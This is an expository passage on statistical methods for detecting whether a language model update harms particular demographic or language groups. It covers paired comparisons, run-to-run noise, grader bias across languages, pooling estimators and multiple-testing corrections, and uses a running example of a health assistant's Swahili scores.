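When nobody has recorded a trait, testers may use a proxy, an observable feature that tends to go with it. Names are a common proxy for race and gender, and OpenAI uses them in a bias test. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), researchers wrote such names into their prompts. They took 25 common surnames for each of four racial groups from US census data, had a language model propose first names, and confirmed that human raters could mostly tell which group a name was meant to suggest. Testers who choose the names know the intended group, but this kind of test leaves out the many Black Americans whose names raters would not recognize as Black.

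Guessing a real user's group is less reliable. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well GPT models could infer traits from the names on 263 X profiles. The models were right about gender 94% of the time and race 69% of the time, and their age guesses were off by about ten years.

High accuracy can also be misleading. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested ten tools, mostly on North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only half the voters and was right about 89.3% of those. A conventional program, pyethnicity, was right about 94.1% of the half it was most confident about. Haiku disproportionately left older Black voters unlabeled, so the voters it did label were not typical of their groups.

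Wrong labels shrink the differences between groups. Among these voters, every tool's labels understated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters, by between 36% and 65%. The same thing would happen to the effects of an update. Suppose the health assistant's developers guess who speaks English as a second language, and 70% of the people they put in that group really do. The rest are first-language speakers, whose score rose by five points. If the misplaced people are otherwise typical, the group's measured change is

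0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (+5) = +0.1

and the two-point loss has vanished.

Pipal and colleagues found that a statistical method called BIRDiE nearly removed this error in their data. It uses probabilities instead of firm labels and estimates race and the outcome together. However, it assumes that a name has no bearing on the outcome once race and place of residence are known. That assumption would be false for an AI model that sees users' names and responds differently because of them.

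Developers can group users by what they use the model for, such as coding or homework, or by account type, such as free or paid. They already have this information, so they don't have to guess about people, and the groups often match what users care about. Jung and colleagues found that none of the eight Claude models in the LMArena votes ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Dividing the prompts into more topics made each topic more specific but widened the confidence intervals, and they settled on 400 topics. A more basic limitation of grouping by use is that each topic's average may rise even if an update harms older people across every topic.

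### Why developers often lack the data

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on fairness or related policy, mostly at technology companies. Nearly all companies that collected their own data knew their users' age and gender. Few companies outside employment, health care and some financial services had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias.

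Privacy law explains much of this difference. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special" categories of data, which include race but not age or gender. Few of the people interviewed thought the law forbade them to collect such data, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk. Many also followed the principle of collecting no more data than a product needs, and it is hard to prove in advance that a fairness test needs data on race. Companies also disapproved of inferring race, partly because users might gain the right to see what the company had guessed about them. Companies that sell software to other companies usually had even less demographic data.

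*Awareness in Practice* (2019), which covers employment, credit and health care, reports that American law requires some companies to collect data on sensitive traits and prohibits others from doing so.

Even where companies are allowed to collect the data, doing so poses risks to the people it describes. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, list loss of privacy, being put in the wrong category, and the possibility that a company will use the data in ways people did not expect. Dividing users into smaller groups makes the privacy problem worse. Many people in a town are over seventy, but perhaps only one of them speaks Hindi and has asked about HIV treatment. The people in the smallest groups, whose losses are easiest to miss in an average, also take the greatest risk by identifying themselves.

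In July 2026, the EU loosened its rules by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, they may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not serve the purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records that this permission was extended to deployers and other providers. The article does not require users to supply such data, so the health assistant's developers would still have to ask for it.

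### Finding the groups where two models differ

If testers have traits on record but don't know which ones matter, they can use an algorithm to find the groups. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, designed a way to compare two models like this. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared it with a much simpler predictor that judges could have used before, the number of prior offenses. You can think of the switch to COMPAS as an update.

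The data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The simple count predicted correctly for 64% of them and COMPAS for 66%, but the two disagreed about 32% of the defendants. Since one of them must be right whenever they disagree, COMPAS was right and the count wrong for about 17% of the defendants, and the reverse was true for about 15%.

To find out where such changes affected racial fairness, Chouldechova and G'Sell looked at false positive rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people labeled high-risk among those who did not go on to reoffend. They measured the gap between Black and white defendants under each model and subtracted one gap from the other:

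D = (new FPR, Black − new FPR, white) − (old FPR, Black − old FPR, white)

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Only the disagreements affect it, because a person whom both models label high-risk adds equally to the old and new rates. If n is the share of non-reoffenders whom only the new model labels high-risk, and o the share whom only the old one does, then

D = (n − o, Black) − (n − o, white)

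The algorithm starts with all defendants in one group and looks for traits that separate high values of D from low ones:

1. For each trait, such as age band, it tests whether D varies between the trait's values. It picks the trait with the smallest P value.
2. It divides the values of that trait into two sets, choosing the division that fits the data best.
3. It repeats both steps within each set. It stops when a further split would make a group too small, or when no trait has a P value below the cut-off after a Bonferroni adjustment, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests.
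4. It prunes the resulting tree by undoing splits that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

The test in the first step is cheap because it requires fitting only one model, in which D is the same for everyone. Each defendant's data then pull the estimate of D up or down by some amount, and over the whole sample the pulls cancel out. If age makes no difference, they should also roughly cancel within each age band. For a trait with K values, the test statistic is

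T = S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂ + … + S_K²/n_K

where S is the sum of the standardized pulls among people with one value of the trait and n is the number of those people. When the trait makes no difference, T follows a known distribution (chi-squared with K − 1 degrees of freedom), from which the P value comes.

On the Broward County data, the algorithm found seven subgroups, which differed in sex, age and the seriousness of the charge. Among young men, the racial gap in false positives was close to zero under the simple count and large under COMPAS. The overall figure for D poorly reflected the results in the subgroups.

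The researchers' other example compares a hypothetical lending model with and without race and marital status as inputs. Among people with no more than a high-school education, the algorithm initially separated three groups, with D values of 0.001, 0.006 and −0.006. Pruning merged them because the differences, though statistically significant in such a large sample, were too small to matter to any borrower.

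### From disparities to losses

D measures the change in the gap between two groups, so it doesn't show whether either group gained or lost. In the lending example, the fuller model approved more men and more women overall. Among unmarried people with a college education, it considerably narrowed the gap between the sexes, but largely by approving far fewer of the men. For someone testing whether an update leaves a group worse off, the loss to these men is the main finding, but D shows only that the disparity shrank.

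Testers can adapt the method by dropping the comparison between races and scoring each case +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is, and 0 otherwise. A group's mean score is its per-group change, so the algorithm can look for traits that separate groups with high means from groups with low ones. Chouldechova and G'Sell allow for this substitution, since their procedure works with other quantities and other valid tests.

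The testers must then check whether each group gained or lost, because the algorithm detects differences between groups rather than losses. It will separate a group that gained two points from one that gained eight, but it will not split the users if everybody lost three. It can also miss combinations of traits, because it considers one trait at a time. In the fictitious table of men and women above, both sexes gain two points and so do both age bands, so the algorithm would not make a first split and would never reach the groups that lost. Testers who suspect a particular combination should therefore enter it as a trait of its own.

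### Why the findings need fresh data

Testers who search through many groups will find some that appear worse off even when none are. Suppose an update changes nothing for anyone, and testers measure its effect in 100 separate groups with a standard error of three points in each. The worst-looking group will typically show a loss of about seven and a half points by chance. If the testers report only that group, readers cannot distinguish this result from a real loss.

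Kearns and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that searched all possible subgroups. They recommend searching only groups that a simple rule can describe, which limits how closely the search can fit noise in the data. Bonferroni adjustments also reduce the number of false splits. Even with both steps, the reported loss will tend to be too large, because the algorithm is more likely to pick out a group when chance has added to its real loss.

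The solution is to use one set of questions to find the groups and another to measure them. If the seven-point loss was due to luck, the same group's expected change on the second set is zero. The second set has to be new questions, because rerunning the models on the old ones would remove only the luck in how the models generate their answers. Splitting the existing questions leaves too few for small groups. The health assistant has 200 Swahili questions, so holding back half leaves 100 for the search and 100 for the confirmation. It is usually better to write more questions for a suspect group once the search has found it.

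### When no one's group is known

Saint-Jacques and colleagues developed a method for LinkedIn that requires no group labels at all. Like many internet companies, LinkedIn tries out changes in live experiments called A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. Companies usually compare the average of some measure, such as visits per user. LinkedIn also compared how unequally the visits were spread, using the Atkinson index, which economists developed to study incomes:

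A = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x)

Here x is each user's number of visits, and ε expresses how much the company dislikes inequality. The index is zero if all users have the same number of visits. Suppose ε is ½ and two users have 1 and 9 visits. The mean of the square roots is 2, its square is 4, and the mean number of visits is 5, so the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. A manager with this ε would be as content with 4 visits each as with 1 and 9, and so would give up 20% of all visits to have the rest spread evenly.

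To find a suitable ε, the researchers asked people to imagine running a company in which half the users account for 95% of a million weekly visits. They then asked how few weekly visits people would accept to bring that share down to 70%. In an experiment, they computed the index separately for users of the new and old versions, and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would explain.

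LinkedIn applied this analysis to thousands of experiments in a little over a year. Changes that had no effect on the average often affected inequality. In one case, a team promoted a feature without reducing average use of the rest of the site, but inequality rose, and the company eventually canceled the change. The team could not have seen this problem from the average, or from comparing groups unless someone had thought to track the right ones.

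But the index cannot tell who lost, or even whether anyone did. The table starts from the two users above and shows four possible updates:

| | User 1 | User 2 | Mean | Index | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Old version* | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.20 | |
| Places swapped | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | User 2 |
| Everyone halved | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.20 | Both |
| Evenly spread | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | User 2 |
| Gain at the top | 1 | 16 | 8.5 | 0.26 | None |

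The index does not depend on who has which number, so it stays the same if two people swap numbers. It also stays the same if everyone loses the same proportion. The only update in the table that raises the index harms nobody. The experiment adds another difficulty, because each user sees only one version and no one can observe how the other would have worked for that person.

Visits are also a doubtful measure for a chatbot. If the health assistant's answers in Swahili became less clear, people might come back to ask again, and the index would count the extra visits as a gain.

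LinkedIn used the index to flag experiments that increased inequality. A core team then met with each experiment's owners and usually recommended investigating the causes, often by comparing members from different countries or members with stronger and weaker networks. These comparisons again required group labels, so the investigation would fail if the company had never recorded the trait that separated members who gained from those who lost.

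## Measuring the change within one group

Once testers know which questions belong to a group, they can subtract the old model's score on those questions from the new one's. They also need to know how far off the result could be. The Swahili speakers' four-point loss is based on 200 questions, and part of it may come from luck, bad translations or the grading.

### Asking both models the same questions

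In a paired comparison, the old and new models answer the same Swahili questions, and testers compare their answers question by question. If each model instead answered its own random sample, a lower score for the new model might only mean that its questions were harder.

Suppose both models get 100 of the 200 Swahili questions right and both get 68 wrong. Another 20 are newly wrong, meaning that only the old model got them right, and 12 are newly right. Testers can score the questions +1, −1 or 0, as in the search for groups. With b newly wrong and c newly right among n questions, the mean score is

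per-group change = (c − b) / n

The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every changed answer has a square of 1 and every other answer a square of 0, so the average of the squares is (b + c)/n. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives

standard error = √( (b + c) − (c − b)²/n ) / n

For Swahili this is √(32 − 0.32)/200, or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −9.5 to +1.5. If the two models had answered separate samples of 200 questions, testers would have to combine the standard errors of both scores:

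unpaired standard error = √( SE(old)² + SE(new)² )

That comes to 4.9 points. To bring it down to 2.8, they would need about three times as many questions for each model.

| Language | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change | Standard error, paired | 95% interval | Standard error, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 210 | 490 | +4 | 0.4 | +3.3 to +4.7 | 0.6 |
| Spanish | 60 | 120 | +3 | 0.7 | +1.7 to +4.3 | 1.4 |
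| Hindi | 40 | 48 | +1 | 1.2 | −1.3 to +3.3 | 2.4 |
| Swahili | 20 | 12 | −4 | 2.8 | −9.5 to +1.5 | 4.9 |

The gains in English and Spanish are clear. In Hindi a small loss is still possible, and in Swahili the data are consistent with anything from a slight gain to a loss of more than nine points.

Testers can't work out the paired standard error from two published averages. The Swahili averages show a net loss of eight right answers, but eight newly wrong answers and no newly right ones would produce the same averages, with a standard error of only 1.4. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences and their standard errors whenever they compare models.

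The usual significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the changed answers. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to be newly right or newly wrong, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 occurs in 22% of sets of 32 tosses, so P is 0.22. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds this exact version too cautious and prefers a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split and gives 0.16 here. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, reports the same preference for small and moderate samples. Neither value is significant, but this doesn't rule out a loss for Swahili speakers.

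The intervals in the table assume that the average change follows a bell curve, which is doubtful in small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Paired comparisons had the same problem. The formula fails completely if a group has 15 questions and none of the answers changed, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width, even though 15 questions are too few to rule out a change. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of possible accuracies and narrow as results come in, but never to zero width.

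### Luck from run to run

A model that chooses its words partly at random would change some answers even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by also comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Suppose two runs of the old health assistant disagree on 24 of the 200 Swahili questions, as do two runs of the new one. The 32 answers that changed between the old and new models are then much less striking, because about 24 would have changed without an update.

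Developers can reduce this noise by having each model answer each question several times and comparing the averages. In Swahili the variance of the question scores is 0.158. Noise between runs contributes 24/200 = 0.12 of that, and the remaining 0.038 reflects real differences in how the update affected different questions. With K answers per question from each model,

standard error = √( (0.038 + 0.12/K) / n )

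The standard error is 2.8 points with one answer per question, as before, and 1.6 with ten. If the measured change were still −4, the interval would run from −7.1 to −0.9, and the loss would be statistically significant. No number of repetitions can bring the standard error below 1.4, because the test still has only 200 questions. Counting ten answers to each of 200 questions as 2,000 separate questions would wrongly give a standard error of 0.9.

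The proportions in this example are realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, found that in paired comparisons, noise between runs usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. For two typical models on HumanEval, an unpaired comparison with one run each needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All the data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for ratings of style or helpfulness.

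Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls its randomness, to remove the noise between runs. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and people will use the model at its normal temperature.

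### Questions that come in clusters

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. But the 200 Swahili questions might be about 50 patients, with four questions on each. If an update makes the model misread a patient's history, all four answers about that patient may become wrong. In the extreme case, where the four answers always change together, the test has only 50 independent observations, and the standard error doubles from 2.8 points to 5.6.

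The usual correction adds up the changes within each cluster before squaring them, so changes in the same direction increase the standard error. Miller applied this correction to single models' scores. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 when the translations of each problem counted as a cluster. Each problem appears only once within a language, so the change for a single language doesn't need this correction. The changes for different languages are still related, because an updated model that fails on a problem in Swahili may also fail on it in Hindi.

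How an analysis handles clusters can change whether a small group seems to have a problem of its own. Herlihy and colleagues reanalyzed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Treating the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that race and sex together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they first averaged the errors across each speaker's recordings, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects of race and sex remained.

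### Translation errors

Developers often test a model in another language by translating an English test, and the translation can be wrong. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM after noticing that strong models did surprisingly badly in French. Professional translators had produced the test, but the meaning of some questions had changed in translation. In one question, "every second glass" costs less, but a German version said "each additional glass". The program that extracted the answers also read numbers in the English format, so it misread the French "2.000" (two thousand).

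After Peter and colleagues repaired both the questions and the extraction, GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0% to 98.4%, and its gap to English shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The repairs may have made some fair but hard questions easier, because the researchers looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models had failed, and retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. Even after the repairs, the smaller model GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English, so not every gap was caused by faulty questions or extraction.

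A paired comparison removes some of these errors. If a mistranslation makes a question unanswerable, both models fail it and it adds nothing to the change. But it also can't reveal a loss any more, so a test with many such questions understates the change. An error that affects one model more than the other is worse. The tables in Peter and colleagues' paper contain a striking case, if one treats a switch from Google's Gemma 3 12B to the larger Gemma 3 27B as an update:

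| Language | Original test: 12B → 27B | Change | Repaired test: 12B → 27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% → 98.4% | +4.0 | 97.2% → 100.0% | +2.8 |
| Swahili | 81.2% → 86.4% | +5.2 | 85.2% → 91.6% | +6.4 |
| Bengali | 74.0% → 45.2% | −28.8 | 85.6% → 91.2% | +5.6 |

The apparent 28.8-point loss for Bengali speakers was actually a gain. The Gemma models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which the original program couldn't read, and the larger model presumably did so more often. With 250 questions per language, a loss that large would have been significant by any test.

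A correctly translated test can still measure the wrong thing. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most of models' mistakes on two common kinds of multilingual test came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, and few from misunderstanding the language. An update that improves a model's mathematics could therefore raise its score on a Swahili mathematics test even if its Swahili gets worse. Real questions from Swahili speakers would make a better test, though someone would still have to judge the answers.

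### Graders that are harsher in one language

Health answers are rarely just a number, so developers often have another language model grade them. These graders may be less reliable in some languages than in others. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models judge the same material in several languages and found that a model's verdicts often differed between languages, especially in those with little training data. Larger models and models with multilingual training were no more consistent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an average agreement across languages of about 0.3, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also cites a grader that hardly agreed with humans in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

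Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers written in English but only 75% of those written in Swahili, and rejects every wrong answer. If both models always reply to Swahili questions in Swahili, the harshness lowers both scores by a quarter and shrinks the four-point loss to three. It can't turn a loss into a gain as long as it treats both models alike. But models sometimes reply in a different language from the question, and an update can change how often they do so:

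| Replies to Swahili questions | Truly right, old → new | Grader's score, old → new | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models in Swahili | 60% → 56% | 45% → 42% | −4 | −3 |
| Old model half in English, new model in Swahili | 60% → 60% | 51% → 45% | 0 | −6 |
| Old model in Swahili, new model half in English | 60% → 56% | 45% → 47.6% | −4 | +2.6 |

In the second row, the grader creates a six-point loss because the new model replies in its users' language, as they would want. In the third, the grader hides a real loss, and users who don't read English are even worse off than the true change suggests. Length or formatting could also create or hide a loss if the grader responds to them differently in different languages.

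A larger test won't correct such an error. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the uncertainty from choosing a particular grader, prompt and temperature stays the same however many questions there are. In Messing's simulations, ordinary confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value as the tests grew, so they missed the true value more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

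*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a study based on 1.07 million scores, concludes that developers must validate both the grader and the way they prompt it separately in each language. To test an update, they also need to check the grader separately on each model's answers, since a grader whose severity is right on average can still favor one model. For small groups, they can often do without the grader. For example, a few Swahili-speaking clinicians could mark two models' answers to 200 Swahili questions (400 answers in all) in a week or so, without knowing which model wrote which. If they check only the answers on which the automatic verdict changed, they will miss any loss that the grader failed to detect.

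### When the groups bring different cases

The best achievable score can differ between groups because some have harder cases, as Belhadj and colleagues argued for medical images. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that such differences are usual for prediction models in general, even with unlimited and perfectly representative data.

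Their second warning is about data that don't represent the people who will use the model. If a patient's chance of being in the data depends on both their group and their outcome, a model that predicts perfectly within the data can be systematically wrong for members of that group outside the data, and the error can't be detected from the data alone.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a "controlled" evaluation to go with the ordinary one. Testers take the whole population and give more weight to the kinds of cases that are common in the group, until the two have the same mix. They then compute

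difference = group's score − reweighted score of the whole population

If the difference is about zero, the mix of cases explains why the group's score differs from the overall one. The researchers tried this on census data from California. Age, schooling, occupation and similar facts explained much of the gap between racial groups in how well a model predicted income, but less of the gap for a model that predicted who had public health insurance.

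When an old and a new model answer the same cases, much of the first warning no longer applies. If Swahili speakers ask harder questions, both models score lower, and the difficulty can't by itself produce a loss. But the mix still influences the size of the change, and even its direction, when an update helps with some kinds of questions and harms others. Suppose that in every language the new model does 6 points better on general questions and 14 points worse on drug doses:

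| Questions | Share about drug doses | Per-group change |
|---|---|---|
| English test | 10% | +4 |
| Swahili test | 50% | −4 |
| What Swahili speakers really ask | 20% | +2 |

The first two rows match the running example. If the developers reweight the English questions so that half are about doses, the English score also falls by four points, and the controlled difference is zero. Swahili is then not the cause, and the developers should work on the model's answers about drug doses. The update still serves Swahili speakers worse if half of their questions are about doses.

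The last row shows why the second warning applies in full. The developers may have collected their Swahili questions from nurses, who ask about doses more often than other users do. Both models answered the same unrepresentative questions, so pairing their answers doesn't correct the bias, and the test shows a loss for a group that gained. If the developers know the real mix of questions, they can reweight the sample to match it, but only on properties they recorded. Pairing doesn't cancel errors in the answer key either. If the key follows American prescribing rules, a new model that has learned Kenyan rules will seem to get worse for Kenyan users.

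Pfohl and colleagues also simulated a kind of update by giving a model access to each person's group. When group membership carried extra information, predictions generally improved for the groups. But sensitivity, the share of real cases the model identifies, often rose while specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly rules out, fell, or the reverse. Pfohl and colleagues' measure of net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of error against each other, did improve. A tester who tracked only sensitivity or only specificity could therefore report a loss for a group that the model now served better.

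They studied models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, mostly ones that fit the data as well as possible. A controlled evaluation can mislead when the model is poor, because it doesn't show whether a group's cases are inherently hard or the model never learned to handle them. The second explanation is often more likely for a chatbot used in a language with little training data.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

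Testers can learn little about a group with ten questions, even from a careful paired comparison. They often drop such groups or merge them into a category called "other". Herlihy and colleagues propose using results from related groups to help estimate the results for small ones. For example, their diabetes data include six Hispanic women over 80, so the estimate for them also draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

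Their method, structured regression, describes each group's true score as a sum:

score = overall level + effect of race + effect of age + effect of sex + effect of this exact combination

It can also include other facts about the group, such as its average number of hospital stays. With a separate effect for each combination, the sum could reproduce every raw score exactly, including all the luck in it. The method therefore looks for the effects that minimize

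Σ (estimate − raw score)² / σ² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of all effects)

where σ is the standard error of each group's raw score. The first part keeps the estimates close to the raw scores, especially in large groups, where σ is small. The second is a penalty that pushes effects toward zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. If λ is zero, the raw scores return unchanged, and if it is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hide a tenth of the data and see which value predicts it best.

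They tested structured regression on these data, divided into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. They knew the true scores from a much larger set of 73,988 hospital admissions. On six measures of performance, structured regression's estimates were substantially closer to the true scores than the raw scores were, with the largest improvement in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and contained the true scores about as often as they should. Two older, simpler methods, which move each raw score partway toward a common average, estimated the scores about equally well but had no standard procedure for calculating confidence intervals.

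*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of sum but a different penalty. It treats each effect as a random draw from a bell curve centered on zero. The width of the curve for age, for example, reflects how much scores tend to vary with age. Given those widths, a standard formula combines the raw scores into the most probable true ones, relying more on a group's own result when the group is large. To set the widths without holding out any data, *SureMap* uses a formula by the statistician Charles Stein that estimates the average error of the results without knowing the true scores.

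SureMap can also use data from other organizations. If several hospitals buy the same model, each can share its group averages and group sizes without sharing any patient's record. SureMap uses these to estimate what is typical for each group, then adjusts that estimate using each hospital's own results.

With a single dataset, SureMap was more accurate than structured regression and the other methods on the diabetes data and on a task in which Llama 3 guessed people's incomes. On a speech recognition task, it only matched the best older method. Sharing data helped more. In a test of one income model in 49 other states and Puerto Rico, using a tenth of the data, the average error was typically half that of the raw scores, and it was lower in all but two places. On 20 sets of speech recordings, it was between two-sevenths and half that of the raw scores. Data from even one other organization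 were enough to beat every method that used a single dataset.

### When pooling hides a loss

Both papers estimate how well one model serves each group, but developers can use the same methods on per-group changes, since these are also averages with known standard errors. Methods like these pull the estimates for unusual groups toward those for the rest. This is a bigger problem for updates, because a group that loses while all the others gain is unusual, and the pull can make its loss look smaller than it is.

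The effect is large in the running example. One of the simpler methods that Herlihy and colleagues tested, empirical Bayes, estimates a group's change as

estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (raw change − μ)

where μ is the typical change and τ² describes how much true changes vary between groups. Applied to the four languages, their formulas give μ = 1.9 and τ² = 3.3. They assume that single questions vary equally in every language, which makes σ² = 4.9 for Swahili. The fraction is then 0.4, and the estimate for Swahili is

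1.9 + 0.4 × (−4 − 1.9) = −0.5

The formula barely changes the English estimate, from +4 to +3.9, but it shrinks the Swahili loss from 4 points to 0.5. Its uncertainty range for Swahili, −3.3 to +2.3, excludes the four-point loss that the developers observed.

Structured regression can completely erase a loss in a small group. Suppose the developers divide each language into three age bands, and eleven of the twelve groups gain 3 points. The twelfth, older Swahili speakers, has only 40 questions and loses 10 points, with a standard error of 6.3. The language and age effects predict a gain of 3 for this group too, so its own effect would have to be −13 to match the data. If the other effects stay fixed, the penalty moves that effect toward zero by λσ²/2, or 20λ points. With λ = 0.5, the effect shrinks to −3, and the method estimates no change. With λ at 0.65 or more, the effect becomes zero,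 and the method estimates a gain of 3 points. In a group of 4,000 questions, the same penalty would move the effect by only about 0.1 points. Cross-validation is unlikely to prevent this, because a heavy penalty works well for the other eleven groups.

SureMap doesn't set effects to exactly zero in this way, but it tunes its widths to reduce an average error that weights each group by its size. A 13-point error in a group of 40 counts no more than a 1.3-point error in a group of 4,000. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased toward "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. They urge users to look at confidence intervals as well.

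A method that pools data across groups can halve the average error and still be wrong about the one group that an update harmed, which is the group the test is meant to find. Pooling does help with most small groups, because 40 questions are weak evidence. Among many such groups, the one with the worst raw result has usually had bad luck, and an estimate near the average will be closer to the truth more often than not. This is why both methods did so well in experiments that averaged the error over many groups.

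Developers should therefore report the raw paired change and its interval for every group, with the pooled estimate beside it. If the raw change for older Swahili speakers is −10 points and the pooled estimate is +3, there is too little data to tell whether the update made the model worse for them, and developers need to test that group on more questions. With 400 questions instead of 40, the standard error would fall from 6.3 points to 2.0, and the same penalty would move the group's effect by a tenth as much.

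Borrowing results from English speakers and younger people pulls the estimate for older Swahili speakers toward a gain, whether or not the update helped them. If other hospitals have compared the same two models on questions from their own older Swahili-speaking patients, SureMap can use those results to estimate what is typical for this group. If the group did worse after the update there too, pooling the results will make the loss easier to see.

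## Judging many groups at once

After measuring the change in every group, developers have to judge the update as a whole, which they can do by flagging or certifying. In flagging, they presume that a group has lost nothing until the data show a loss. In certifying, they presume that some group has lost more than an agreed margin until the data rule that out. The choice matters most when there is too little data to tell either way, as with the 200 Swahili questions, because a developer who only flags will release the update and one who insists on certifying will hold it back.

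Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely when a developer flags groups that appear worse off. If the developer instead has to certify that no group is worse off, each extra group is another test the update must pass, so a harmless update is more likely to fail.

### Flagging the groups that lost

Testers decide whether to flag a group with a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of a loss. The null hypothesis is that the group lost nothing. Swahili speakers lost 4 points, with a paired standard error of 2.8 points. That is a change 1.42 standard errors below zero, which gives a P of 0.08, so a tester working at the 5% level would not flag the group.

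Suppose the developers test 20 groups, none of which the update affected. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Drug regulators worry about the same problem, because a company that tests an ineffective drug in enough ways will probably find one in which it appears to work. In a 2017 draft guidance, the US FDA calculated that ten independent tests at the 5% significance level give about a 40% chance of at least one false finding, and it counted separate analyses of patient subgroups as multiple tests.

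The chance of at least one false finding is called the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 20 groups and a cut-off of 0.05, testers flag only groups with P at or below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

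Holm's method gives the same guarantee and flags at least as many groups:

1. Sort the P values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20. If it is at or below that, flag the group.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/19, the one after that with 0.05/18, and so on.
4. Stop at the first P value above its cut-off, and flag no more groups.

The cut-off can safely rise after each flagged group because that group either really lost or is already a false alarm. If 15 of the 20 groups are unaffected, testers can flag at most the five groups that really lost before the first false alarm, so the cut-off is then at most 0.05/15. The chance that any of the 15 unaffected groups has a p-value below 0.05/15 is at most 5%.

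The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those reported. Testers again sort the P values, but compare the smallest with 1 × 0.05/20, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. They find the largest P value at or below its cut-off, then flag that group and every group before it. The table shows the five smallest P values from a fictitious test of 20 groups; the other 15 are above 0.05.

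| Rank | P value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00263 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0025 | 0.00294 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.00313 | 0.0125 |
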